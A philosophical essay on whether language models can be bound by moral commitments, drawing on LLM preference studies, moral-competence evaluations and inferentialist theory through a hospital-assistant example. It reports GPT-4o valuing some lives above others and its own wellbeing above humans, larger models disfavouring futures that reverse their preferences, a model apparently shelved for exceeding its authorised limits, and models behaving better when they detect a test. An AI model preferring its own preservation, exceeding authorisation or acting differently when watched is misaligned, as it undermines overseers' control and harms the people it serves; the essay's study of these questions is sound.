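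A model's preferences can be coherent and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A dispositionalist who counts any stable ranking as a commitment must say that GPT-4o was committed to these priorities, even though its developer presumably never intended them.

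The rankings were quite robust. With GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. The rankings correlated strongly across these variations. They also changed little when the questions came in the middle of long software-engineering logs. This is good evidence that the rankings are stable across rewording, but weaker evidence that they persist under pressure, because a software log may distract a model but contains no arguments against the model's answers.

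### Answers that change with the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about stability. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Some versions listed the possible answers from "very important" to "not at all important", and others reversed the order. They also varied whether a model had to reply with a number or with the words of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers from 15 countries.

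In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had the models judge job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They used 100 pairs of letters for each of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three dimensions. The effect was large for long-term versus short-term orientation (0.770) and close to zero for attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Telling a model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed its preferences on three dimensions, although the researchers had chosen these roles because they should not lead to different views of a letter's quality.

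They also repeated the comparison of lives from different countries with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some of the 11 countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the researchers added a middle option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

### How both findings can be right

The two groups agree that GPT-4o favours some countries when it has to choose, but they disagree about what this reveals. Dispositions are tied to circumstances, and having to choose between two countries is a different circumstance from being free to choose neither. GPT-4o could be disposed to favour Japan when forced to choose and to favour no country otherwise. Similarly, a nurse who thinks two patients deserve equal care may still tend to go first to the one nearer the door.

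Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording of their questions but always made the models choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues changed the task itself, by adding a neutral answer or asking for reasons. A model's preferences can stay the same when the questions are translated into Arabic and still disappear when it is allowed to answer "No preference". The studies also asked about different things. Many of the 500 outcomes, such as receiving $10 and receiving $500,000, are so unequal that almost any sensible ranking would put them in the same order, whereas a model may have only a faint preference about the tone of a cover letter.

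The exchange rate of ten to one also sounds more extreme than it may be. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of saving N lives in a country as a·ln(N) + b, where a measures how much the number of lives matters and b measures how much the model favours that country. If a is the same for the United States (US) and Japan (J), the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is:

*N = e^((b_J − b_US) / a)*

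For N to be 10, the difference between the two values of b has to be about 2.3 times a. That is also the difference in utility between saving one life and saving ten in the same country. If a model's choices depend strongly on the number of lives, a rate of ten to one therefore reflects a strong bias towards Japan. But if they hardly depend on the number, a slight bias is enough to produce the same rate.

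The neutral answers may not reveal GPT-4o's real preferences either. Mazeika and colleagues remark that a model may deny favouring any country if asked outright, so "No preference" could simply be the answer that training has made most acceptable. And if a ward has one free bed and two patients who need it, somebody has to decide who gets it. Still, a one-letter answer about imaginary lives is weak evidence of how an assistant would allocate a real bed, since it might ask for more information or suggest drawing lots.

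Both groups also had to choose which variations to disregard. When the models had no clear preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference and averaged the answers over both orders, which made their utility functions fit better. Khan and colleagues counted sensitivity to the form of a question as evidence that a model has no stable preference. As with Smith's forgotten carrying, the answers alone don't show which of them are mistakes.

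### Stated values, choices and training

A model's general statements may not predict its judgments about particular cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The values the models endorsed in the abstract barely predicted their judgments of concrete situations. A model could therefore rate loyalty to patients as very important on a questionnaire and still see nothing wrong with a nurse who gossips about them. The study compared two kinds of statement, so it doesn't show whether the model itself would gossip.

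Mazeika and colleagues came somewhat closer to comparing preferences with conduct. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a Boston museum, and checked whether its answer was the option it had ranked highest in the forced choices. In the largest models, the two matched more than 60% of the time. That is well above what guessing among many paintings would produce, but the ranking still failed to predict a substantial share of answers. The test also recorded only what models said they would do. A fairer test of an assistant's discretion would give it access to a record and a task that it could finish faster by disclosing the record.

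Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They took profiles from United States census data, had a language model answer as each imaginary citizen, and collected six votes on each question. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to match the votes. On questions it had not trained on, its agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

This shows that training can change a model's choices considerably, but how far the change extends is less clear. The training and test questions came from a single collection of comparisons among 373 outcomes, so many test questions were probably new pairings of outcomes the model had seen in training. On open-ended questions, the model gave its highest-ranked answer 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% after.

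Training on written principles might produce broader changes than training on votes, because a principle applies to cases nobody has voted on. But Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, thinks that both human feedback and training on a written "constitution" often fail to give a model a consistent grasp of ethical conduct across situations. Testing whether training on the hospital's rule has this broader effect would require comparing an assistant's conduct before and after the training, in cases the training didn't include. The test would have to measure conduct because an assistant could become better at reciting the rule without acquiring the disposition to follow it.

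In the same experiments, models showed something like the wants about wants that matter to Lewis. Mazeika and colleagues had models rank possible futures in which their own preferences had changed. Larger models ranked a future lower the more severely it reversed their current preferences. The researchers don't claim that the models resist retraining, but the result suggests that a ranking can include a preference for keeping that ranking. This would be welcome if the ranking were good, but GPT-4o's ranking of lives would be a worrying one to keep.

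### The roadmap for testing moral competence

Even perfectly stable answers might not be based on moral considerations. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to do so on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, an assistant that refuses everyone who asks for a patient's records responds appropriately to a journalist, but it would also refuse the surgeon who is about to operate on that patient.

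Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing for competence. The first, which they call the *facsimile problem*, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Philosophers' standard dilemmas and commentary on them are all over the internet, so a model can give a good answer by repeating what people have written. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches, the researchers therefore want new questions designed to expose imitation, such as one involving artificial insemination and a confusing family tree.

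Another difficulty is *moral multidimensionality*, meaning that many considerations bear on a moral decision and their relevance depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The researchers propose changing such details one at a time to see whether a model's answer changes only when it should. They also recommend varying the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

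The remaining difficulty is *moral pluralism*. Moral standards vary between cultures and professions, but people all over the world use the same model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points to a related problem in the roadmap: a single model can give answers from incompatible moral standpoints. One user might read that a family has a right to know a patient's diagnosis, and another that informing the family would betray the patient.

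The model may still have a moral disposition. A nurse can explain the chaplain's view to one family and the hospital lawyer's view to another without sharing either. A test has to separate describing a standpoint from endorsing it, which is hard when a model will endorse whichever standpoint a user requests. The two answers might also come from a consistent tendency to apply the norms of the country where the user lives. If so, GPT-4o and its contemporaries did not apply those norms very accurately. When Khan and colleagues instructed their five models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as people in different countries were from one another. A better prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94.

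May does not believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. His confidence about current systems is a little surprising, since the roadmap's main criticism is that nobody yet has adequate tests. According to UAB Reporter, he and his colleagues think demonstrated competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale. That seems right, because a model that refuses the journalist for the relevant reason is more likely to refuse a stranger with an unfamiliar excuse.

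Brophy disagrees about what testers should look for. He thinks a system is fit for use if it reliably behaves much as a good human agent would, can take correction and can give people satisfactory explanations. He doesn't require these explanations to describe how the system reached its answer, since a model often constructs them afterwards. That they are often constructed afterwards is a good reason not to test competence by asking a model for its reasons. But the roadmap's method of changing one detail at a time doesn't depend on explanations. If the assistant refuses Dr Lind's request while he is off the case, grants it once he is back on, and gives the same answers whatever the colour of his tie, its behaviour, at least, is responding to the relevant consideration.

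That method still measures dispositions, though more complicated ones than a tendency to refuse. It also measures competence rather than commitment. A confidence trickster may be very good at identifying what would hurt his victims and what they would regard as a betrayal, and use this skill to deceive them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026) comes close to equating competence with commitment when it describes the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate moral reasoning while lacking "stable underlying commitments". A model could reason well about each case without having stable tendencies, or have very stable tendencies and reason badly.

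### Finding what matters in a messy case

Researchers have begun to test parts of moral competence separately. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared how well six models, professional philosophers and people without training in ethics identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them and combined them into a judgment. The models generally did better than the untrained people on the sort of short, tidy cases that other researchers use. But several models did worse than the untrained people on new cases written for the study, which buried the relevant features among irrelevant details.

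A ward is more like the second kind of case. The fact that a patient is about to infect his wife may appear in one line of a long note about his diet and parking permit. An assistant that overlooks that line won't weigh the wife's safety against his privacy, even if it would have done so well.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results from tests of eight models on cases to which the researchers had added morally irrelevant material. The additions significantly changed how many moral features the models listed, but had much less effect on the content of the lists. For example, a model might split "harm to the wife" into two items without adding a new consideration.

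These results are compatible, because the 2026 study tested whether noise changed the models' answers and did not compare those answers with human ones. A model that missed the wife in both the tidy case and the messy one would count as stable. Kilov and colleagues compared the models with people, so they could detect such an omission, but their results depend on which philosophers and untrained participants they chose.

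Weighing the features seems to be harder for models than avoiding harmful advice. The blog post *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* summarises a study by Chiu and colleagues in which models scored 77.5% on average for avoiding harmful recommendations but only 41.5% for integrating competing considerations and justifying the trade-offs. An assistant could do well on the first measure by telling the nurse to consult the ethics committee, which may be sensible advice but would not help her weigh her promise against the danger to the wife. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly criticise existing tests for concentrating on verdicts and neglecting the quality of the reasoning.

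### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also test models against limits they have set themselves. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

This was a judgment about a tendency. One lapse in thousands of trials might have been a fluke, but a model that cannot be relied on to respect its limits lacks the disposition to respect them, or has it too weakly. Tests can establish that quite well without a theory of commitment. They are less informative about the cause. A model might tend to ignore its limits, or it might tend to respect them but often misjudge where they are, like the nurse who misread the staff list and showed a record to the wrong doctor. These faults would need different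 remedies. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to vary how clearly it stated the limits and how much the model could gain by crossing them.

OpenAI decided what GPT-6.1 Astra was authorised to do and judged the model's conduct by that standard. It did not conclude from the tests that the authorised scope was wider than it had thought. No further testing of the model could have supplied the standard, just as no record of the nurse's Friday dinners could show what she had promised her patient.

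If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, OpenAI would have learned that the model tended to stay within its limits in situations like those in the test. OpenAI would not have learned whether the limits were right, or whether they placed an obligation on the model or only on OpenAI. Hospital staff withdraw an infusion pump that keeps delivering the wrong dose and return it to the ward once it passes inspection, without thinking that the pump has broken or made a commitment.

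## Whether a language model can be bound by a moral commitment

If hospital staff ask the ward's AI assistant why it refused a journalist's request, it replies that patients' records are confidential. They can withdraw a faulty infusion pump, but they can't ask it why it delivered the wrong dose. If a patient asks the assistant to keep his diagnosis from his sister, it may write "I promise". A nurse who said this to him would be bound by it. Whether the assistant is bound depends partly on whether a machine can give and ask for reasons, a question Brandom discussed years before such assistants were possible.

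### Brandom's doubt about machines that talk

In the third chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom examined a thesis he called pragmatic AI functionalism. Its supporters think the ability to use a language breaks down into simpler abilities that an algorithm could combine. Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism*, explains that things without a language must be able to have these simpler abilities. Otherwise the thesis would explain language use by an ability that only language users have.

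Brandom's doubt arises because further information can spoil a good inference, as the lack of oxygen did with the dry match. Any belief might in principle affect any inference, so a speaker who learns something new seems to have to check all her other beliefs. This is one form of the frame problem.

Language makes the problem worse because speakers can invent endless new properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, but nobody wonders whether the floor will still hold them. Speakers have to ignore nearly everything they could consider. Brandom argued that only a language user can do this, because ignoring something requires being able to attend to it, and picking out fridgeons requires language. If he is right, any list of the abilities that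 make up language use will include one that already requires language.

Schaefer replies that animals cope with a similar problem. A lioness stalking a zebra does not consider whether to spin round three times first, although she would learn to consider it if a circus fed her for spinning. A dog can learn that it may lie on the bed when its owner is out, and that the slam of a certain car door means the owner is back. A functionalist could start from whatever abilities animals use to ignore what is irrelevant. Schaefer also finds no clear argument in Brandom that ignoring cannot be broken down further, only a footnote suggesting that nobody knows how to break it down. Brandom could answer that a lioness can never attend to fridgeons, but it isn't obvious that ignoring a wider range of things requires a new kind of ability.

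Language models make the dispute more pressing. A computer runs one by adding, multiplying and comparing numbers, none of which requires a language. If the model nevertheless uses language in Brandom's sense, an algorithm has done what he doubted it could do. Training the model doesn't avoid this conclusion. Brandom allowed that people acquire some abilities through training that no algorithm could build out of simpler ones, but a trained model still produces its answers by a procedure that one could write out in simple steps. He would have to say either that his doubt was mistaken or that the model, however fluent, isn't really giving reasons.

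### The same behaviour under five views

Suppose the assistant refuses every improper request for six months. It withdraws Dr Lind's access when he leaves the case and restores it when he returns, and it tells callers that patients would stop confiding in staff if their records leaked. Then the developer retrains the model, and the next day the assistant gives the record to a visitor posing as a doctor. The table shows what each view requires for the assistant to be committed to confidentiality, and what that implies about its behaviour.

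| View | What the assistant needs | The six months of refusals | The disclosure after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | A stable tendency to refuse | It was committed if it would also have refused under pressure and in unfamiliar cases. | Its commitment has ended or become narrower. |
| Brandom's view | A place in a practice whose members hold one another to commitments | The refusals alone do not show that it had such a place. | If it was bound before, it has broken its commitment. |
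| Habermas's view | The ability to accept or reject a norm for reasons in a discussion with those affected | Its explanations count only if it could also be moved by a better argument. | The rule is as valid as before, because its validity never depended on the assistant's conduct. |
| Moral realism | On many versions, the ability to recognise what is right and act on it | It qualifies only if it refused because disclosure would wrong the patient. | The disclosure is bad for the patient whether or not the assistant could have known better. |
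| Expressivism | Acceptance of a norm of silence | It acted on the norm and avowed it, which is close to what Gibbard requires. | It may have stopped accepting the norm, but people can still insist that it must not disclose records. |

Gibbard's criterion looks the easiest to meet after the dispositionalist's, because the assistant tends both to act on the norm and to avow it. But if it would avow the opposite norm just as readily if a user asked, its avowals and its refusals probably have different causes. Someone could also deny that it has any states of mind.

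The views differ more over the disclosure. If a commitment is only a tendency, the developer can end it by changing the model, and the patient has no grounds to complain of a broken promise. If it is a status, retraining does not end it, just as a nurse who loses her resolve is still bound by her commitment. An expressivist can accept both descriptions by saying that "committed" is used to describe the assistant's state in the first and to endorse a norm in the second.

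### Conversations in which only people keep score

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that no language model is committed to anything. He describes conversations between people and models as asymmetric because only the people enforce standards of correctness, only they bear commitments and answer for the consequences, and the model's words have practical standing only if people take them up. When the assistant writes "I promise", only the patient keeps score, by treating the words as a promise, deciding whether to rely on them, and complaining if the record leaks.

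Fenoglio thinks a more capable model would make no difference, except that people would forget the asymmetry more easily. He holds that undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge what one does, impose sanctions and withdraw one's entitlements. In his view, no behaviour could show that a system has this position, and he defends the restriction as "by design rather than by evasion". He therefore isn't impressed by experiments in which models accurately describe their own tendencies. They show a causal link between a model's internal state and its report, but not that anyone could hold the model to the report.

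He supports this with Kripke's argument that nothing about an isolated system determines which rule it follows. But the argument applies just as well to an isolated nurse. She has commitments because she lives among people who hold her to them. The assistant isn't isolated either, because the staff rely on it, correct it and stop relying on it when it goes wrong.

It is also not obvious that people do all the enforcing on the ward. If the nurse starts to open the record for Dr Lind, the assistant may tell her that he has left the case, remind her of her promise and lock the file. Fenoglio would say that this warning becomes a move in the conversation only when someone accepts it. But a student nurse's warning may also have no effect until someone listens. Fenoglio needs to explain why the student is assessing her colleague and the assistant isn't. He can't appeal to anything the student is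 able to do, because he denies that the difference is one of ability.

His claim about uptake also has an awkward consequence. Suppose the assistant sends a diagnosis to an insurer's computer, which automatically raises the patient's premium. If nobody reads the message, Fenoglio has to say that it has no communicative standing. Yet the patient's confidence has been betrayed, and it has cost him money. Fenoglio can answer that the hospital is responsible for the breach, which seems right, but then the breach does not depend on a human reader.

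### Whether a model can own what it does

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar verdict by considering what happens inside a model. He argues as follows:

*1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that bears commitments.*
*2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.*
*3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.*
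*4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot take their actions as their own, so they lack this free will.*
*5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.*

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way, which Keshet calls derived intentionality. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has only malfunctioned, whereas someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because her thought means something to her. In Keshet's view, the assistant's sentences are about a patient only in the way the reading is about the temperature.

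The title of his paper refers to how a model generates text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the assistant has a 90% chance of starting its answer with "No" and a 10% chance of starting with "Yes", it will start with "Yes" in about one conversation in ten, and no decision explains why that conversation differs from the other nine. Keshet is right that such randomness isn't choice. However, developers can remove it by always taking the most probable fragment, and he does not think that would turn the model into an agent. Nor would random noise in the nurse's brain stop her from being an agent. The randomness in text generation therefore refutes a bad argument for the assistant's agency but does little to show that the assistant isn't an agent.

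The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Keshet defends it with John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding, and with Stevan Harnad's point that symbols defined only by other symbols need something outside them to give them meaning. He argues that the same applies to models that process images and sound, because they often make little use of those inputs and rely on associations between words.

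Keshet also describes a model's training as predicting the next fragment of text that people have written, and states that sampling plays no part in it. That fits the first stage of training, but the answers that raters later score are usually the model's own, so those answers affect how it behaves afterwards. This doesn't prove that the model owns its answers, but his description leaves out the part of training that most resembles correction.

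Brandom would object to the second premise. He explains what a word is about by its role in reasoning among people, so the word "record" depends on others for its meaning whether the nurse or the assistant uses it. Fenoglio follows Brandom and considers it a mistake to look for meaning inside a system. Keshet and Fenoglio agree that the assistant has no commitments, but their reasons conflict, because Keshet takes meaning to be intrinsic to a speaker while Fenoglio takes it to depend on a shared practice.

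On Brandom's account, people can also undertake commitments without taking them as their own, as the drunken recruit did when he accepted the shilling. But the recruit can admit, once sober, that he enlisted. The assistant can write "I should not have disclosed that", but part of the dispute between the two sides is whether writing this counts as admitting anything.

### Competence without feeling

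Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a machine could in principle be a person even if it had no experiences. They start from John Rawls's later political philosophy, in which someone counts as a person if she has two "moral powers": the capacity to understand, apply and be moved by fair terms of cooperation, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is good in her own life. Rawls wanted citizens with different philosophies to be able to accept this account, so Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think he could not add a controversial requirement such as sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad.

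Rawls required citizens to act *from* principles of justice, not merely in accordance with them. This seems to require a motive, which a machine without feelings might lack. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls was worried about people who comply only while it suits them, and that he needed a commitment that would hold even when breaking it would be advantageous. Training, written principles or software that blocks forbidden actions might do in a machine what conscience does in a person.

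Such a commitment would also be easier to test. Researchers could simulate a series of votes, placing the system in the majority in some and the minority in others, and check that it applied the same principles throughout. They might also look inside the model to see whether a principle of justice was causing its choices. Nobody can test the nurse in these ways, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that she may not be certain of her own motives. They acknowledge that a model might behave better when it detects a test.

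On this account, acting from a principle is a robust disposition, so some objections to dispositionalism apply again. A nurse might keep silent under any pressure, but only because she dreads the matron. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that a test should include a case where the matron orders her to talk. This is a good answer, because enough variations would reveal which consideration moves her, though not which considerations ought to move her. A nurse on the concealing ward might be devoted to her colleagues' rule and follow it even if she suffered greatly for it.

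An agent can also have the moral powers without having a particular commitment. A student on her first visit to the ward may have both powers in full without having promised the patient anything. If the assistant had both powers, it could be bound, but something further, such as a promise or a job, would have to bind it to this patient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that current systems have the powers, and they doubt that future ones will acquire them unless someone deliberately designs them to.

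Ryan Simonelli's essay *Sapience without Sentience* supports part of this case from within inferentialism. Brandom distinguishes sapience, the grasp of concepts, from sentience. Inferentialists hold that someone grasps a concept by mastering the inferences that involve it, and Simonelli argues that a model could in principle learn these from text alone. It could then understand what it was saying without feeling anything. His argument conflicts directly with Keshet's use of Searle and Harnad. It seems easier to accept for "confidential" than for "red", since people don't learn what confidentiality is by seeing it. But someone can understand what a promise of silence would rule out without ever having made one.

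### A norm from inside, a disposition from outside

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, suggest a way to reconcile norms with dispositions. They take it from Sapalski, who drew on a distinction by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An observer who knows nothing about traffic laws can record that cars stop when a light turns red, while a driver treats the red light as a reason to stop. Similarly, Arai and Tsugawa propose that what participants follow as a norm may, seen from outside, be a disposition "of the language game itself". The disposition belongs to the whole practice, so one participant's lapses need not change the norm.

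They think that feedback from people brings a model into such a practice. Once the developer has turned raters' comparisons into rewards, it adjusts the model to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

*r(x, y) − β · KL*

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to request x. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. Arai and Tsugawa regard a poor rating as a kind of sanction. They conclude that norms can be part of the natural world, because models can also rate one another with no people present and a physicist could describe the whole process.

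This is more plausible as a claim that the practice has two correct descriptions than as a reduction. Brandom's gerrymandering objection would apply to a reduction, because the dispositions of a whole ward fit many norms, just as one nurse's do. Even if both descriptions are correct, the outside one doesn't show who is taking part in the practice. An observer might record that the lock on the drug cupboard keeps out everyone without a key, but the lock isn't following a norm. Similarly, a low rating makes an answer less likely in future, but the formula doesn't distinguish an answer the model was not entitled to give from one that raters merely disliked.

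Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether language models are rational enough to use concepts. They also see a conflict between inferentialism, which starts from whole claims, and neural networks, which calculate with continuous quantities.

### Sanctions

Fenoglio and Arai and Tsugawa both connect commitment with sanction, although they disagree about whether models can be sanctioned. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn similarly argue in *AI Assertion* that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first condition. Further training for accuracy may let it meet the first, but they think it still fails the second.

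Under their condition, the raters' scores are probably the wrong kind of sanction. The assistant told the patient, not the raters, that his record was safe, and the patient can't lower its score. He can stop confiding in it, but his distrust makes no difference to the assistant unless it keeps a memory of him. A nurse who loses a patient's trust, by contrast, notices that he no longer tells her things, and she usually knows why.

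Someone can be bound by a commitment without ever facing a sanction for breaking it. Suppose a nurse promises a dying patient to keep his secret, nobody else knows of it, and she is emigrating the next morning. She will never be reproached for breaking the promise, but she is bound by it. At most, a reproach has to be *appropriate* if she breaks it. This condition is plausible, but "appropriate" is itself a normative word, so it can't help explain commitments in non-normative terms. The condition also doesn't settle whether the assistant is bound, because someone who already thinks the assistant made a promise will find it appropriate to reproach it.

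The kind of sanction also matters. After a leak, the hospital can cut off the assistant's access to records, as it can suspend a nurse. But it suspends the nurse for something she did, and she can ask for a hearing, argue that the visitor had a forged badge, or accept that she was careless. If the hospital only switches the assistant off, it is protecting patients from a hazard, as it might by taking away a pump. The case would be closer to the nurse's if the assistant could contest the decision and a good argument from it could change the outcome. One could build such a procedure now, but Keshet would still regard the assistant's defence as a string of probable words.

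### Copies, retraining and new conversations

A promise has to last until the time comes to keep it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that a model that runs for only a few minutes could be a person, and they expect a candidate for personhood to need memory, stable dispositions and "continuity of commitments". They also point out that an artificial person could split into many duplicates, merge them again or return to an earlier saved state. Each possibility raises a question about who is bound by the promise.

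Suppose the patient asks the assistant on Monday not to tell his sister anything, and it writes "I promise". The sister asks on Tuesday, in a new conversation with no record of Monday's. If Monday's conversation made the promise, that conversation no longer exists, and Tuesday's conversation promised nothing. If the promise came from the assistant that the hospital runs from day to day, the assistant is still bound by it, even though it has forgotten. Patients will naturally assume the second, since they call the assistant by one name and expect it to be there tomorrow. The hospital could avoid the difficulty by saving each promise in a file that every conversation starts from, much as nurses hand over notes at the end of a shift. But a night nurse who keeps a promise she reads about in the notes is honouring her colleague's word or the ward's, and this may describe the assistant better than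 saying that it keeps its own promise.

Copying has no close parallel among nurses. If the hospital runs forty copies of a model and one makes a promise, the other thirty-nine have the same dispositions, so a dispositionalist might say that all forty are committed. On the view that commitments depend on what someone undertook, only the copy that promised is committed, just as a nurse's promise doesn't bind her twin. Merging copies can produce a conflict. One copy might promise the patient not to tell his wife about his infection, while another promises his wife to tell her about anything that endangers her health. If the hospital merged them, the resulting model would have two promises and could keep only one. Brandom's theory can describe this conflict, as it can when a person makes two incompatible promises.

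Retraining is a harder case. Most of us think that a nurse who has gradually become cynical over twenty years is still the person who made the promise, but a developer can change a model's tendencies in an afternoon, or replace it with another company's model under the same name. No fact about the network seems to determine when the old assistant has ceased to exist. When a hospital merges with another, it keeps its debts because people have agreed on rules for transferring them, and they could adopt similar rules for assistants' commitments. Such rules would be enough for someone who thinks commitments are statuses within a practice, but not for Keshet, who holds that a commitment depends on an agent's recognising an earlier action as its own.

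A useful test case is an assistant that makes a promise and is then restored from a copy saved before it did. A nurse who lost all memory of the past week in a fall could learn from her colleagues what she had promised and take it up again. Someone could also tell the restored assistant what it had promised, and it would probably say that it will keep the promise. A sceptic can fairly object that it would say the same about a promise it never made. But the nurse might also believe a colleague who lied to her, so the objection doesn't show that only she can resume a commitment.

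### When people treat the assistant as committed

Fenoglio comes close to suggesting that people could make the assistant bound by treating it as bound, just as their attitudes can make a piece of paper into money. He describes taking part in a normative practice as having "a standing conferred within human scorekeeping", and if people confer this standing, they could presumably confer it on a machine. He leaves open whether artificial systems might gain it under future institutions. His asymmetry therefore holds however capable models become, but it might not hold if people came to deal with them differently.

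Treating something as committed takes more than talking as if it were. People shout at vending machines that keep their coins, but nobody gives the machine a chance to explain itself or thinks it could release a customer from a debt. For the ward to treat the assistant as it treats a nurse, patients would have to be able to challenge it, it would have to be able to answer, and the staff would have to treat some of its challenges to them as legitimate. Brandom's idea of reciprocal recognition suggests the same.

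Even then, the staff could be mistaken. Brandom denied that just any attitude creates a commitment. The hominids who beat the man with a leaf in his hand, for example, were wrong to do so. If something must make it *correct* to treat the assistant as bound, the fact that people treat it that way isn't enough. Keshet would add that a practice built around a machine with no point of view is a pretence, however elaborate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take nearly the opposite view about personhood. They think that if a system showed the same competence and autonomy as people do, we should presume it our equal instead of demanding proof of an inner life. Their argument concerns systems far more stable than the ward assistant, and it doesn't support presuming that every fluent program has made the promises it writes.

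The staff may also have bad reasons for calling the assistant committed. Managers who wanted to avoid blame could say that it had promised confidentiality and broken its promise. The blame would then fall on something that could not compensate the patient, and the people who gave it his record would have an excuse.

### Who answers for a breach

Keshet holds that responsibility for language models stays with their designers, deployers and users, and with institutions. Fenoglio similarly assigns responsibility for the consequences to the people who endorse a model's output and put the model to use. Keshet and Fenoglio identify who could be responsible, but each party's share of responsibility depends on what happened.

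Suppose again that a visitor posing as a doctor obtained the record. He lied, so he bears some of the blame. The developer bears some if it knew the model was easy to deceive and told the hospital otherwise. The hospital bears some if it let the assistant release records without checking anyone's identity. A nurse who left her account open to the visitor would also bear some. These are moral judgments, and a court might divide liability differently.

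The hospital is the first party responsible to the patient. It took his record, promised to protect it and decided to use the assistant, and he had no say in which model it bought. The hospital may then have a complaint against the developer, but the patient should not have to work out whether a wrong number in a network or a badly written instruction caused the leak. The hospital owes him an explanation even if everyone took reasonable care.

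Butlin and Viebahn consider the idea that people can make assertions by proxy through a machine that cannot assert anything itself. The assistant's "I promise" could work in the same way. If the hospital has authorised the assistant to give patients assurances, the words on the screen are the hospital's promise, much as a printed letter would be. If the hospital has not authorised them but knows that patients rely on them, it can hardly disown them after a leak. In either case, the hospital can be bound and owes the patient confidentiality, whether or not the assistant can be bound too.

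Even if the assistant did turn out to be committed to protecting the hospital's records, the hospital would still be responsible for them, as it is when each of its nurses has promised to protect them. Accepting that the assistant could also break its word would add another party that can be held responsible, without excusing any of the others.

### What would settle the disagreements

Better explanations of how models work could resolve part of the dispute between Brandom and Schaefer. If researchers could trace how a model disregards the parking permit and notices the infection, in steps that don't presuppose an understanding of language, they would have the account that Brandom thought nobody knew how to give. He could still ask whether the system was giving reasons in doing so. Dispositionalists can settle more by experiment, but they also have to say which lapses count as mistakes.

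Keshet and Simonelli disagree about whether mastering inferences is enough for understanding. More correct answers from the assistant will not settle this, because both can expect it to draw the right conclusions about confidentiality. A model that made better use of images and sound would remove one of Keshet's reasons for doubt, but it would not affect Searle's argument. In the dispute with Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, tests can help show how robustly a system acts on a principle, but they cannot show whether acting from a principle involves anything more than that robustness.

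Fenoglio's position would be clearer if he said whether the assistant would have commitments in a hospital that gave it a lasting memory, let patients challenge it, let it contest a suspension and required staff to answer its objections. If he said no, he would have to name what was still missing, and it could not be a capacity. If he said yes, his disagreement with the more favourable writers would be largely about how hospitals are run at present. Arai and Tsugawa would also have to explain what these changes added if a rater's low score was already a sanction.

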